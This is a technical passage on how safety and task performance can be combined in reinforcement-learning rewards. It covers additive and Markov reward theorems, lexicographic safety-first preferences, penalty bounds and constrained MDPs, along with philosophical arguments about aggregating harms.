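Ke and Zhang's theory also includes a recursive method that evaluates the risk in one attribute given the result in the other. It matters for a third gamble, in which one fair coin determines whether there is an accident and another determines whether the agent finishes the task. This gamble is an even mixture of gambles 1 and 2, so expected utility can't rank it above both. Averaging each attribute first makes all three tie.

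The recursive method can rank the third gamble highest. Suppose each safety result is worth 1 if the agent is safe or 0 if it has an accident, plus the square root of the chance that the agent then finishes the task. Gambles 1 and 2 both average 1, while the third averages about 1.21. Ke and Zhang give the example of a policymaker who cares about social mobility, and so prefers parents' and children's wealth to be independent rather than always equal or always opposite. Such preferences violate the independence axiom, so no reward's expected value can represent them.

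Additive expected utility fits all of these methods, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Designers who accept an additive reward therefore don't need to choose whether to average or combine the attributes first, but the order can matter with any other way of combining them.

Additive independence is not always reasonable, and Ke and Zhang discuss a well-known experiment that shows why. People choose between a sure gain of $2.40 and a 25% chance of winning $10, and separately between a sure loss of $7.50 and a 75% chance of losing $10. At least 28% take the sure gain and the risky loss. Together, these choices give them a 25% chance of being $2.40 ahead and a 75% chance of being $7.60 behind. The opposite choices would leave them $2.50 ahead or $7.50 behind at the same odds, which is ten cents better either way.

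A summed reward can make the same mistake. Suppose a company's agent earns money from tasks and loses money through accidents. An engineer scores the earnings and the losses separately, taking the square root of each amount and counting losses as negative, then adds the scores. The worse pair then gets a higher expected total (−0.82) than the better pair (−1.95). If the company cares only about its money, the engineer should add up the dollars before applying any curve.

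### The Markov Reward Theorem

An agent usually acts many times, and its return is a sum of rewards across steps. Bowling and colleagues apply the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms to histories to find out when this second sum is justified. A history is a finite sequence of transitions, each consisting of an observation and the action that follows it.

The four axioms give every history h a utility u(h). They also give each step a reward, which is the amount the new transition adds to the utility of the history so far. But calculating that reward may require the entire history. A Markov reward, which depends only on the latest transition, requires a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference.

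In words, if the same transition t comes before two histories, the strength of preference between them changes by a factor γ(t), which is between 0 and 1 and is the same for every pair of histories. Strength of preference may seem to require numbers, but gambles can express it. If the gap between A and B equals the gap between C and D, then an even chance of A or D is as good as an even chance of B or C. Bowling and colleagues use this idea with unequal chances. Writing q for 1/(1 + γ(t)), t·A for A with t placed in front, and ~ for "exactly as good as", the axiom is

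q(t·A) + (1 − q)B ~ q(t·B) + (1 − q)A

With γ(t) = 1, all the chances are one half, and this becomes the two-gamble test applied to time. Each gamble has an even chance of including the extra step t and an even chance of A or B. The designers must not care whether the extra step comes before A or before B.

With γ(t) = 0.5, the chances are two-thirds and one-third. Suppose A is a delivery worth 10, B is a failure worth 0, and t is a minute of waiting with a reward of −1. Waiting and then delivering is worth −1 + 0.5 × 10 = 4, and waiting and then failing is worth −1. The left side is ⅔ × 4 + ⅓ × 0 = 2⅔, and the right side is ⅔ × (−1) + ⅓ × 10 = 2⅔.

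The Markov Reward Theorem states that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a reward r and a discount γ for each transition such that expected utility ranks the gambles and

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

The main step of the proof applies the fifth axiom with h as A and the empty history, whose utility is set to 0, as B. Taking expected utilities and multiplying by 1 + γ(t) gives u(t·h) = u(t) + γ(t)u(h), so the reward r(t) is u(t), the utility of the transition on its own.

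If γ is the same for every transition, repeating the formula gives the ordinary discounted return. If γ can vary, the formula also covers tasks that end, with γ = 0 at the last step. Designers can multiply all the rewards by a positive number without changing the ranking, but adding a constant to each reward can change it, because an extra point per step would favour longer histories.

The fifth axiom generalises two axioms from *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*. The first, Memoryless, requires A to be at least as good as B exactly when t·A is at least as good as t·B. Together with the first four axioms, it is equivalent to temporal γ-indifference with any positive discount, including discounts above 1. The second, Additivity, requires that replacing one shared opening with another never changes a comparison, even when the histories are parts of larger gambles. It corresponds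 to γ = 1 throughout.

To rank policies by the histories they produce, Bowling and colleagues assume that one policy is at least as good as another if, from some time onwards, the history it has produced so far is always at least as good as the other's. Abel and Ho stress that this assumption is a choice in *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026). Designers who link policies to histories differently may need different axioms.

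### What the state has to record

If a delivery robot knocks someone over and that transition has a discount of 0, a delivery after the accident adds no reward. But if the robot delivers the parcel first and knocks someone over on the way back, it keeps the delivery reward. For the accident to cancel that reward, the penalty has to depend on whether the robot has already delivered the parcel, so the state must record the delivery.

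Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, prove that some tasks have no Markov reward at all in a given environment. In one of their examples, the only acceptable policies are those that take different actions in two states. A security robot might have to lock exactly one of two doors each night, so that the building keeps one exit. If it visits each door once, and the reward at each door depends only on what it does there, then

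total(lock first only) + total(lock second only) = total(lock both) + total(lock neither)

The two acceptable policies therefore can't both score higher than the two unacceptable ones. Locking the first door reverses the preference about the second, which under the fifth axiom would require a negative γ. The problem disappears if the state at the second door includes whether the first is locked.

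Adding rewards over time also doesn't account for whether accidents cluster. Suppose one robot has an independent 1% chance of an accident on each of 100 days. Another has a 1% chance of a hidden defect that causes an accident every day, and is otherwise safe. Both average one accident, so any reward that adds a fixed penalty per accident scores them equally, with or without a constant discount rate. But the first robot has a 37% chance of no accidents, while the second has a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of 100. *Recursive Preferences, Correlation Aversion, and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (2023) studies people who prefer outcomes to be independent across periods, and who would choose the first robot.

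Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that designers generally can't build such an attitude to risk into the reward for each step. If two Markov rewards rank every sequence of states and actions in the same order, and the discount is at least 0.5, then one return is the other multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant. So no Markov reward can produce the logarithm of an existing return or any other standard risk-averse curve. The proof covers every sequence of states and actions, including those the environment makes impossible. In an environment where the agent never returns to an earlier state, other transformations can exist, but the designers would have to know that environment in detail.

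Adding the running total to the state solves the problem when rewards are undiscounted. If the designers' utility is a curve f over the total, each step's reward can be the change in f, and these changes add up to the final utility. However, the agent then has a larger state to learn about.

A penalty on variance is harder to repair. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives 0 or 1 with equal probability and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1, which is better if the penalty is more than 2 per unit of variance. The agent can follow that policy only if it remembers the first reward. They attribute the failure to the fifth axiom, and adding the first reward to the state makes the best policy possible. But the penalty also breaks independence,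 because it ranks a certain 1 above a certain 0 but an even chance of 1 or 0 below a certain 0. No expected total can therefore reproduce the whole ranking, even if the agent has a perfect memory.

### Goals set on several expected returns

Suppose the designers keep safety and performance as separate rewards and rank policies using only each policy's expected safety return and expected performance return. Skalse and Abate's first theorem is that if some scalar Markov reward gives the same ranking in the same environment with the same discount, then a weighted sum of the two rewards does too. This holds for any number of rewards, and the weights can be any real numbers, including negative ones.

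The proof relies on writing a policy's expected return as a sum, over state–action pairs, of each pair's reward times its expected discounted visit count. If the ranking depends only on the two returns, any two policies that match on both must tie on the scalar reward. Because all three returns are linear in the visit counts, this means the scalar return must be a weighted sum of the other two. The technical part of the proof shows that the available policies cover enough different visit counts for this argument to hold.

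The theorem excludes, for example, the goal of making the lower of the two returns as high as possible. Suppose policy A has a safety return of 10 and a performance return of 0, policy B has 0 and 10, and policy C has 4 and 4. This goal ranks C first. But a weighted sum with positive weights always ranks A or B above C, because C's total is 4 times the sum of the weights, while the average of A's and B's totals is 5 times that sum. Skalse and Abate show that strict priorities and minimum levels for expected returns also can't be expressed as a weighted sum, except in trivial cases.

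Skalse and Abate compare the result to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. In 1955, Harsanyi proved that if a group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is, the group's expected utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. His theorem covers all gambles over a finite set of outcomes, whereas Skalse and Abate had to prove theirs for only the gambles that some policy can produce, over infinite sequences.

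The theorem requires the reward to reproduce the whole ranking of policies. Making one chosen policy the best is trivial if that policy picks a definite action in each state, because the designers can give a reward of 1 for that action and 0 for every other. Skalse and Abate require the whole ranking because training in a complex environment seldom finds the best policy, so the reward must correctly compare the imperfect policies that training does find. Abel and colleagues make a similar point about an agent crossing a grid that contains a goal and a fire. Specifying only the best route doesn't establish whether walking into the fire is worse than standing still.

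This standard is strict because a reward fails it by ranking two terrible policies in the wrong order, even if the choice between them would never come up in training. Designers who know roughly which policies training will produce could accept a reward that ranks only those correctly.

The theorem also doesn't imply that every scalar reward is a weighted sum of safety and performance, because a reward for a single step can contain an interaction between them, as the STAIR reward, S × (H + 2), does. Suppose half of one policy's answers are safe (S = 1) with H = 1 and half are unsafe (S = −1) with H = 0, while half of another policy's answers are safe with H = 0 and half are unsafe with H = 1. Both policies average 0 for safety and 0.5 for helpfulness, but the first has an average reward of 0.5 and the second −0.5. The reward depends on whether safety and helpfulness occur in the same answer,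 which the separate averages don't record. If the designers add S × H as a third component, the STAIR reward becomes a weighted sum, with weights of 2 on S, 0 on H and 1 on the product.

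## What if safety comes strictly first?

The robot's designers might always prefer a run with more clearance, however late the parcel arrives, and consider arrival time only between runs with equal clearance. This kind of preference is lexicographic, like dictionary order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match.

A sum can reproduce the ranking when there are three clearances and three arrival times. If the clearances score 0, 3 and 6 and the arrival times score 0, 1 and 2, the nine combinations have different totals, from 0 to 8, and one step of clearance is worth more than any improvement in arrival time. The same method works for any finite table if the weight on safety is large enough that its smallest step is worth more than the whole range of performance scores.

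Strict priority therefore passes every cancellation test. Each test involves only finitely many levels of safety and performance, and a sum can always represent strict priority over finitely many levels. A sum can no longer do this when safety varies continuously.

### Why no score works on a continuum

Suppose clearance can be any distance between 0.5 and 1.5 metres, and some function scores every run correctly. At each clearance, the early run scores higher than the late one, so we can pick a fraction between the two scores. A late run at a wider clearance scores higher than an early run at a narrower one, so the intervals between these pairs of scores never overlap, and each clearance gets a different fraction. But all the fractions can be put in an infinite list and the clearances can't, so there aren't enough fractions for every clearance to have its own, and no such function exists.

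Putting safety strictly first violates solvability. An early run with 1.0 metre of clearance ranks above a late run with 0.9 metres and below a late run with 1.1 metres, so solvability requires some clearance at which a late run ranks equal to the early one. No such clearance exists, because the late run ranks lower at 1.0 metre or less and higher at any greater clearance.

Strict priority for safety satisfies the Archimedean condition only trivially. It still violates the condition in its everyday sense, because no number of improvements in arrival time makes up for losing a millimetre of safety margin.

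Putting safety strictly first can rule out a sum of safety and performance scores even when a single number can rank the runs. If the designers consider only clearances that can be written as fractions of a metre, Fishburn's condition for a numerical representation holds, so some scalar ranks the runs correctly. But in a sum, any increase in clearance would have to raise the safety score by more than the whole range of performance scores. Infinitely many fractions lie between 1.0 and 1.1 metres, so the safety score for 1.1 metres would have to be infinitely higher than the score for 1.0 metres.

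A real sensor reports clearance to about the nearest centimetre, so the list of levels is finite again. But the levels form a continuum when safety is measured by risk, because a policy's accident probability can take any value from 0 to 1, even if every run is either safe or unsafe.

### Hausner's theorem

Strict priority violates only one of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, continuity. In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner worked out what the other three imply without it. Preferences between gambles satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence if and only if each outcome has a list of utilities

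u = (u₁, u₂, …, u_d)

such that the designers average each entry over the possible outcomes and then compare the averages lexicographically. The first entry that differs decides. If continuity holds as well, one entry is enough, and the theorem reduces to ordinary expected utility.

Designers can shift each entry, multiply it by a positive number, or add any multiple of an earlier entry to a later one without changing the ranking. Adding safety to the performance entry is harmless because performance matters only when two options tie on safety, and then both get the same addition. Adding performance to the safety entry would end safety's strict priority. Russell (2020), in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, extends the result to gambles with infinitely many outcomes, where the lists of utilities may have to be infinitely long.

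### The Safety First axiom

Hausner's theorem doesn't specify how many entries the list needs or what they mean. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) give a simple condition that leads to exactly two entries. They assume one critically unsafe outcome, here called the disaster, and an axiom named Safety First. Under this axiom, if gambles p and q are both certain to avoid the disaster, then a gamble that gives the disaster with any positive probability, however small, and p otherwise is worse than q.

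Putting safety strictly first breaks continuity. Suppose p is better than q. Continuity requires that, for some probability α, a gamble that gives p with probability α and the disaster otherwise is exactly as good as q. If α is below 1, the gamble carries some risk of disaster, so it is worse than q. If α is 1, the gamble is just p, which is better than q. So no α makes the gamble exactly as good as q.

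Shakerinava and colleagues keep continuity for gambles that avoid the disaster. Each safe outcome then has a utility of (0, u′), where u′ is an ordinary performance utility, and the disaster has a utility of (−1, 0). The average of the first entry is the negative of the probability of disaster, so policies with a lower chance of disaster rank higher. The second entry breaks ties by expected utility given safety. Suppose policies A and B each have a 0.1% chance of disaster, and their expected utilities given safety are 2 and 5. Policy C has a 0.2% chance of disaster and an expected utility given safety of 100. The ranking from best to worst is B, A, C.

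For runs with many steps, they add the assumption that past events don't affect preferences about what follows. The performance entry for a step followed by the rest of a run is then

(chance that the rest is safe) × reward for this step + γ × performance entry for the rest

A robot that delivers its parcel and then causes the disaster therefore gets no credit for the delivery.

In an ordinary finite MDP with discounting, some deterministic policy is best from every starting state. Shakerinava and colleagues prove the same for lexicographic rewards. In each state, the policy picks the action with the best long-run performance among those with the best long-run safety value. Constrained MDPs, which limit expected cost, may have no such policy, because they violate independence as well as continuity.

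The proof requires a discount on every entry. The Safety First utility doesn't discount the probability of disaster, so the theorem doesn't cover that utility exactly as it stands.

### When risks almost never tie

Two policies seldom have exactly the same probability of disaster, so performance would seldom decide between them. Commenters on *Torture and Dust Specks and Joy*, a LessWrong post that defends infinite gaps between harms, object that someone who cared infinitely more about avoiding a fatal crash than about reaching a destination would never drive. Under Safety First, a delivery robot would stay in the depot if every trip added even a tiny risk of disaster.

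The post's author replies that nobody can tell whether granola or cereal is more likely to destroy the universe, so people can reasonably choose breakfast by taste. A commenter answers that granola's manufacturer might have interests in oil, and that even a slim connection like that should settle the choice.

A trained agent's estimates of two risks nearly always differ in some decimal place, so the agent will rarely find a tie, even if a person making an everyday choice might treat undetectable differences as ties. If the agent applies strict priority to those estimates, noise in the safety estimate will often determine its choice despite a large, real difference in performance.

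### The Archimedean trap

Alexander (2020) argues in *The Archimedean trap* that real-valued rewards are too limited to produce artificial general intelligence. In one example, a robotic surgeon could carry out an endless series of bad procedures, each significantly worse than the one before but all significantly better than killing the patient. If "significantly" means a reward gap of at least 1, the rewards for the procedures must eventually fall below the reward for death, whether that is −1,000,000 or any lower number.

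The argument works only if there are infinitely many grades of harm with a minimum gap between them. A finite list of harms causes no problem. An infinite list is also fine if only the order matters, since the procedures could have rewards of −1/2, −3/4, −7/8 and so on, with −1 for death. But Alexander points out that the gaps then shrink towards zero, so an agent that maximises expected reward would treat the later procedures as almost as bad as death.

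Readers may doubt that surgery has infinitely many significant grades, so Alexander also uses mathematical theories. Each theory in an endless series can prove the consistency of the one before it, and a further theory is stronger than all of them. He argues that a general intelligence should at least be able to attempt the task of writing strong theories. But attempting a task doesn't require training on a reward that matches its structure, since a model trained with ordinary rewards can still reason about infinite quantities.

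Alexander uses an example with two buttons to answer a more practical objection, that a very large finite reward is good enough. The red button always gives a reward of 1. The blue button gives an infinite reward on presses 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, doubling each time, and nothing on the others. If the designers replace the infinite reward with 1,000,000, the agent eventually chooses the wrong button. After press 1,048,576, the next blue reward is another 1,048,576 presses away, and the red button would give more in that time. The designers could make the blue reward grow with the wait, but Alexander objects that they would then be writing the correct behaviour into the reward by hand, which is feasible only in an environment they fully understand.

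Alexander suggests learning from preferences instead of numerical rewards, or using a number system that includes infinite values. In one such system, formal Laurent series, death could have a reward of −1/ε, where ε is positive but smaller than every positive real number. To compare a/ε + b with c/ε + d, we compare a with c first, then b with d if a and c are equal. For two levels of priority, this is Hausner's list in another notation. *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory* (2025) develops a related representation for expected utility. Alexander considers Laurent series fairly practical for simple environments but too limited for general intelligence. He prefers the much larger system of surreal numbers, though he hesitates to call it practical.

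### When a finite penalty is enough

No finite reward works for the blue button because the wait has no upper limit. In many environments the temptations are limited, so a finite penalty can work.

Suppose the reward is performance minus a penalty C for an accident. Policy A has expected performance f and accident risk a, and policy B has higher performance g and higher risk b. The safer policy wins when

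f − C·a > g − C·b

which rearranges to

C > (g − f) / (b − a)

The designers want this to hold for every pair of policies in which one is riskier. This holds if the penalty exceeds the largest possible performance gain divided by the smallest possible safety loss.

Suppose a shortcut gains 5 points of performance and adds 0.4 percentage points of accident risk. The accident penalty must exceed 5 / 0.004 = 1,250 to outweigh the gain. With a penalty of 1,000, the extra risk lowers the expected reward by only 4 points, so the agent takes the shortcut. If another shortcut gains the same 5 points but adds only 0.004 percentage points of risk, the penalty must exceed 125,000.

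The bound can be much higher than necessary, because the largest gain and the smallest loss may come from different pairs of policies. The exact requirement is the largest ratio of gain to loss within any one pair.

A finite MDP has finitely many policies that pick a definite action in each state. If every run ends and rewards are undiscounted, one of these policies is best for any given scalar reward. With some finite penalty, the best policy is therefore the safest one, or the best performer among the safest if several are equally safe.

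Such a penalty still doesn't reproduce the designers' whole ranking. Suppose one policy carries no risk of an accident, and another performs 5 points better but has a one-in-a-billion chance of one. Strict priority ranks the riskier policy lower, while a penalty of 1,250 leaves it ahead by almost 5 points. The difference matters if training stops at an imperfect policy, which is why Skalse and Abate wanted rewards to rank all policies correctly.

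Discounting raises the penalty needed for delayed accidents. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) models an accident as a state that the agent can never leave, with a reward of −C at every step. The environment is deterministic, safe actions always leave a way to stay safe, and unsafe actions lead to an accident within H steps. A safe agent earns at least r_min per step forever. An unsafe one earns at most r_max per step until the accident and −C from then on. Safe actions therefore win if

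C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max

With rewards from 0 to 1 and γ = 0.99, C must exceed about 0.11 if accidents follow within 10 steps, 1.7 if they follow within 100 steps, and 151 if they follow within 500 steps.

### Estimating the smallest sufficient penalty

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, look for a penalty that makes the best policy as safe as possible whatever the task rewards are. They consider runs that end either at a goal or in an unsafe state, without discounting. Their "Minmax penalty" is, in size,

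(highest step reward − lowest step reward) × D / C

unless the lowest step reward is already more negative. Here C is not the penalty but the environment's controllability, which is roughly the smallest difference that a change of policy makes to the chance of ending safely. D is the diameter, the longest expected time that any policy takes to finish. The formula has the same structure as the bound above, with a limit on the performance gain on top and the smallest safety loss underneath. If step rewards range from −0.1 to 1, runs last up to 20 steps on average, and the smallest safety difference is 5 percentage points, the penalty is 440.

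They also state that any smaller penalty produces an unsafe policy. This is too strong, because when the safest route to the goal is also the most rewarding, the agent takes it without a special penalty. In their own four-state example, a smaller penalty was sometimes enough.

Computing D and C requires knowing how every policy behaves, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues have the agent estimate the penalty as it learns. The agent uses the gap between the lowest and highest values it has estimated so far as the penalty, which it receives whenever it enters an unsafe state. The estimate leaves out controllability, although the penalty tends to grow as the agent has more accidents.

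One test used a small grid with a patch of lava, where a quarter of moves were replaced by random ones. Small fixed penalties produced unsafe policies, and large ones slowed learning. The learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well. In a harder simulation, a robot had to reach a goal without touching any hazard. Its failure rate was much lower with the learned penalty than with ordinary training or two methods that limit expected cost, but it earned less task reward.

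The method covers only accidents that end the run, and it treats them all as equally bad. Nangue Tasse and colleagues suggest smaller penalties for lesser harms, so that breaking a vase would be penalized less than hitting a baby. Enough extra task performance could then outweigh a lesser harm, so safety would no longer come strictly first for those harms.

### Rewards with no upper limit

In the November preprint *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, Balogh (2026) asks what happens when the reward for an agent's own task keeps growing. The title refers to AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's proposal that AI should care for people as a mother cares for her child. In Balogh's simulated world, an agent earns a reward of 3 for bringing water to a thirsty person in time. If the penalty for neglecting the person is c, the agent prefers its own task once the reward for that task exceeds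 3 + c. The agent therefore neglects the person when the task reward exceeds 13 under a penalty of 10, or 1,003 under a penalty of 1,000.

Multiplying the value of a harmful action by a small number doesn't solve the problem either. With a multiplier of 0.01, a single reward of more than 3,391 still gives the harmful action the highest value.

Balogh also proves how large a penalty must be to suffice. If the agent's values for its actions can lie anywhere between −M and M, the penalty must exceed 2M, because a permitted action could be worth −M and a forbidden one M. This is the earlier bound when the largest gain is 2M and the violation is certain.

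When values have no limit, Balogh uses a veto that removes forbidden actions before the agent compares the rest. Compressing the values also works. The logistic function σ always lies between 0 and 1, so if a permitted action with value t scores 1 + σ(t) and a forbidden one scores σ(t), every permitted action scores higher than every forbidden one, and no score is infinite.

Compression preserves safety's priority only when the agent compares actions already classified as permitted or forbidden. Suppose an engineer uses the same scores as rewards for safe and unsafe outcomes. A guaranteed safe outcome with t = 0 scores 1.5, while a gamble with excellent performance either way and a 10% chance of an unsafe outcome averages about 1.9. Safety no longer comes strictly first, because averaging lets better performance offset the risk of an unsafe outcome.

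Balogh's veto worked in small simulated worlds, with no avoidable harm in 486 episodes. But it grades each action by the worst result that could follow, so a one-in-a-million chance of poisoning someone gets the same grade as a 50% chance. If every available action carries some chance of poisoning someone, they can all get the same grade, and the agent then chooses between them by its own reward. To avoid this, a veto on outcomes needs some way to distinguish small risks from large ones.

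### Does anyone really put safety first?

Norcross (1997) argues in *Comparing Harms* that most people don't put safety strictly first. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour in the United States would almost certainly save many lives each year. Higher limits bring only convenience, yet most people don't think the country is obliged to adopt the 50 mph limit. Anyone who thinks it is obliged faces the same argument for 40 miles per hour, then 30, and then for abolishing private cars.

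Many of the same people would say that no number of cured headaches could justify killing an innocent person. Norcross examines eight ways to separate the two cases and rejects them all. For example, he argues that it makes no moral difference that nobody can identify the victims of a higher speed limit, because a governor who bombs a ruined city without learning the survivors' names does no less wrong than one who records their names first. He also rejects the appeal to consent, because children and people who die from exhaust pollution have not accepted the risks of the road, even if drivers have.

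Perhaps the difference is that the speed limit only lets people die, rather than killing them. Norcross replies that this explanation works only if killing one person is worse than letting any number of people die. Killing one person would then be worse than letting everyone die, including that person.

Norcross's other argument uses a series of harms, each slightly milder than the last. One death is less bad than some large number of mutilations, which are less bad than an even larger number of somewhat milder injuries, and so on down through broken ankles and sprains to mild headaches. If "less bad" is transitive, one death is less bad than some number of mild headaches. To reject that conclusion, a defender of strict priority has to identify a harm in the series that is worse than any number of the next milder harm. If that harm is death, then one death is worse than the severe mutilation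 of everyone in the universe.

Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing risks. One death seems better than five million people each facing a one-in-a-million risk of death, which would kill five on average. Those risks in turn seem better than five million day-long headaches.

There is still a case for giving safety some kind of priority. Keating, in *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, bases this priority on autonomy, because serious injury takes away people's ability to pursue almost any aim. American health and safety rules often require more precaution than a cost-benefit comparison would. But Keating (2005), in *Pricelessness and Life*, also accepts that society must trade lives against other goods, even convenience. A high but finite exchange rate fits both positions. Fried (2015) doubts that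 critics of adding up harms have found any coherent rule for risky conduct that avoids adding up harms in some form.

### Replies that use thresholds

The philosopher Larry Temkin defends a limit on how bad a minor harm can get. On his scale of badness, torture can score up to 10 and two years of it scores 7, but a hangnail never scores above 1, however long it lasts. This resembles compressing the values. Norcross tests the scale with a chain of lives that starts with two years of torture, where each later life has a slightly milder pain that lasts much longer. If each life is worse than the one before, the scores must keep rising from 7, so they can never fall to a hangnail's 1. The scale is therefore consistent only if some life in the chain is no worse than the one before it.

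Zhang (2024) defends another reply, partial aggregation, in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*. On this view, numbers count in some trade-offs, such as one life against several lives, but not in others, such as a life against headaches. If designers apply this view to each pair of options and also accept every link in Norcross's chain, their preferences form a cycle. They would choose one death over many mutilations, and so on through milder but more numerous harms to a huge number of headaches, but they would choose the headaches over the death. No scalar reward can represent cyclic preferences, whether or not the reward is a sum.

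A threshold on risk can cause the same problem. Suppose designers ignore differences in accident risk below 0.5 percentage points and let performance decide.

| Policy | Accident risk | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 0 |
| B | 0.4% | 5 |
| C | 0.8% | 10 |

They prefer B to A and C to B, because the two options in each pair count as equally safe. But they prefer A to C, because the difference in safety between those two is too large to ignore.

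The designers could instead allow 0.5 points of slack from the safest policy available. That removes the cycle, but the choice between B and C then depends on whether A is an option. They choose B when all three are available, because the slack is measured from A, but they choose C when A is removed. A scalar reward can't reproduce this either, because it ranks B and C the same way in both cases.

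### Hard constraints in Claude's constitution

Strict priority is easier to apply to an agent's own actions than to the probability of an outcome. If a rule forbids one kind of action, all other actions comply equally, so the agent can choose among them by performance without comparing tiny differences in risk.

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, uses strict rules sparingly. Most of it concerns "factors and priorities that we want Claude to weigh" in reaching holistic judgments. Anthropic currently asks for nuanced reasoning in "weighing the values at stake when avoiding harm". It separately lists hard constraints, such as never giving significant help to a bioweapons attack.

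Most harm avoidance under this constitution therefore involves trade-offs, which a finite exchange rate could in principle represent, but the hard constraints don't allow any. When Anthropic announced the constitution, it said that such rules make a model's actions more predictable, transparent and testable, and that it uses them for some especially high-stakes behaviours. It also acknowledged that rules can work badly in unforeseen situations or when a model follows them too rigidly. Norcross's argument about killing one person to save everyone describes such a situation.

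Hard constraints still require judging probabilities. A harmless-looking virology question might have a one-in-a-million chance of helping an attacker. If the constraint covered every such chance, Claude could answer almost no biology questions. If it covers only significant help, someone has to decide how likely and how large the help must be before the constraint applies, and that decision trades safety against usefulness.

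## What if safety is a limit rather than a goal?

A delivery company might accept one minor collision per 10,000 trips and want the fastest deliveries it can get within that rate. Reducing collisions below that rate is then worth nothing to the company, and no gain in speed makes up for exceeding it.

The standard model for such preferences is the constrained MDP, which has more than one reward. The agent maximises its expected return on one reward, and its expected return on each of the others must reach a set minimum. With one reward for performance and one for safety, the agent looks for the highest expected performance among policies that satisfy

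expected safety return ≥ θ

where θ is the limit. Many researchers use a cost instead of a safety reward and require the expected total cost to stay within a budget.

Shakerinava and colleagues compare a limit on risk with a penalty for risk and with strict priority for safety. In their example, an agent wants a short path to a target, and its risk is the share of the path that crosses an unsafe region. The agent goes round the region under strict priority and takes a shorter path through it under a penalty. With a limit, it goes round if no risk is allowed and cuts through if the limit is loose enough.

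### How a limit breaks independence

Bowling and colleagues show that a limit on expected safety violates two of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Their agent chooses left (L) or right (R) twice, which gives four possible runs.

| Run | Performance | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

The limit requires expected safety of at least 0. The designers prefer any gamble that meets the limit to any that doesn't. Among the gambles that meet it, they prefer those with higher expected performance.

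Let A be an even chance of RL or RR, and let B be LL for certain. A meets the limit and B doesn't, so the designers prefer A. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent gets the chosen gamble or the safe run, RR.

| Gamble | Expected performance | Expected safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 1 | −1 |
| Half A, half RR | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Half B, half RR | 0.5 | 0 |

Both mixtures meet the limit, so the designers now prefer the one with B because it performs better. Independence rules out this reversal because RR is equally likely in both mixtures.

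The preference reverses because RR is safer than the limit requires. The limit applies to an average, so safe occasions can offset dangerous ones. RR's surplus safety exactly offsets B's shortfall, so B's higher performance becomes acceptable. A has no shortfall, so the surplus makes no difference to it.

Some designers want a limit that lets safe periods offset unsafe ones. A factory with an annual emissions quota can reasonably run a dirty process one day because it ran clean ones on other days. The same trade is harder to defend in a robot that pushes past a pedestrian because the streets were empty all morning.

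The limit also breaks continuity. Let D be an even chance of LR or RR, which has expected performance 0 and expected safety 0. The designers prefer A to D, and D to LL, which misses the limit. Continuity requires some chance p of A, and otherwise LL, to be exactly as good as D. But the expected safety of that gamble is −(1 − p), so it misses the limit and is worse than D whenever p is below 1. When p is 1 the gamble is simply A, which is better than D. (Bowling and colleagues use RR in place of LL here, but RR meets the limit, so the example needs one of the unsafe runs.)

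Therefore, no reward's expected total can reproduce the designers' ranking of gambles, whether or not the reward is a sum of safety and performance. If the designers consider every gamble that misses the limit equally bad, a single number can still rank all gambles. For example, the number could be a gamble's expected performance if it meets the limit and −1 if it doesn't. This number isn't an average of scores for the separate runs.

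### The Lagrangian method

Engineers usually train agents under a limit with a reward that looks like an ordinary weighted sum:

performance + λ × safety

The weight λ is called a Lagrange multiplier, and the training algorithm keeps changing it:

new λ = old λ + step size × (θ − average safety)

If the agent falls short of the limit, λ rises and safety counts for more. If the agent is safer than necessary, λ falls, though never below zero. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as "a learned price of constraint violation". The designers choose the limit, and training finds a trade-off between safety and task performance that enforces it. That trade-off therefore depends on how hard it is to be safe in that environment, as well as on what the designers want.

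Designers cannot always replace the problem with a single additive reward by freezing λ at the best value found in training. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that this always works, and gives a two-state example in which it fails.

### Why freezing the multiplier fails

Szepesvári labels the two states left and right, but here they are a crowded corner and an empty street. At the corner, a robot can wait, which earns 0 for both performance and safety, or push through, which earns 1 for performance and −1 for safety. On the empty street, it can only drive on, which earns 1 for both. The discount factor is 0, so only the first step counts. Expected safety must be at least 0.

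Let β be the probability that the robot starts at the corner, and p the probability that it waits when it does. Then

expected performance = β(1 − p) + (1 − β)

expected safety = −β(1 − p) + (1 − β)

The limit requires p to be at least (2β − 1)/β. Waiting lowers performance, so when β is above one half, the best policy waits with exactly this minimum probability.

| Chance of starting at the corner (β) | Best chance of waiting there | Expected performance |
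|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1/3 | 0.8 |
| 0.75 | 2/3 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

When β is 0.75, a robot that always pushes through has an expected safety of −0.5, which misses the limit. A robot that always waits meets the limit but has an expected performance of 0.25, half of what it could get by randomising. The best policy also depends on where the robot tends to start. The more often it starts on the empty street, the more often it may push through the crowd. An ordinary finite MDP with discounting has an optimal policy that requires neither randomness nor knowledge of the starting state.

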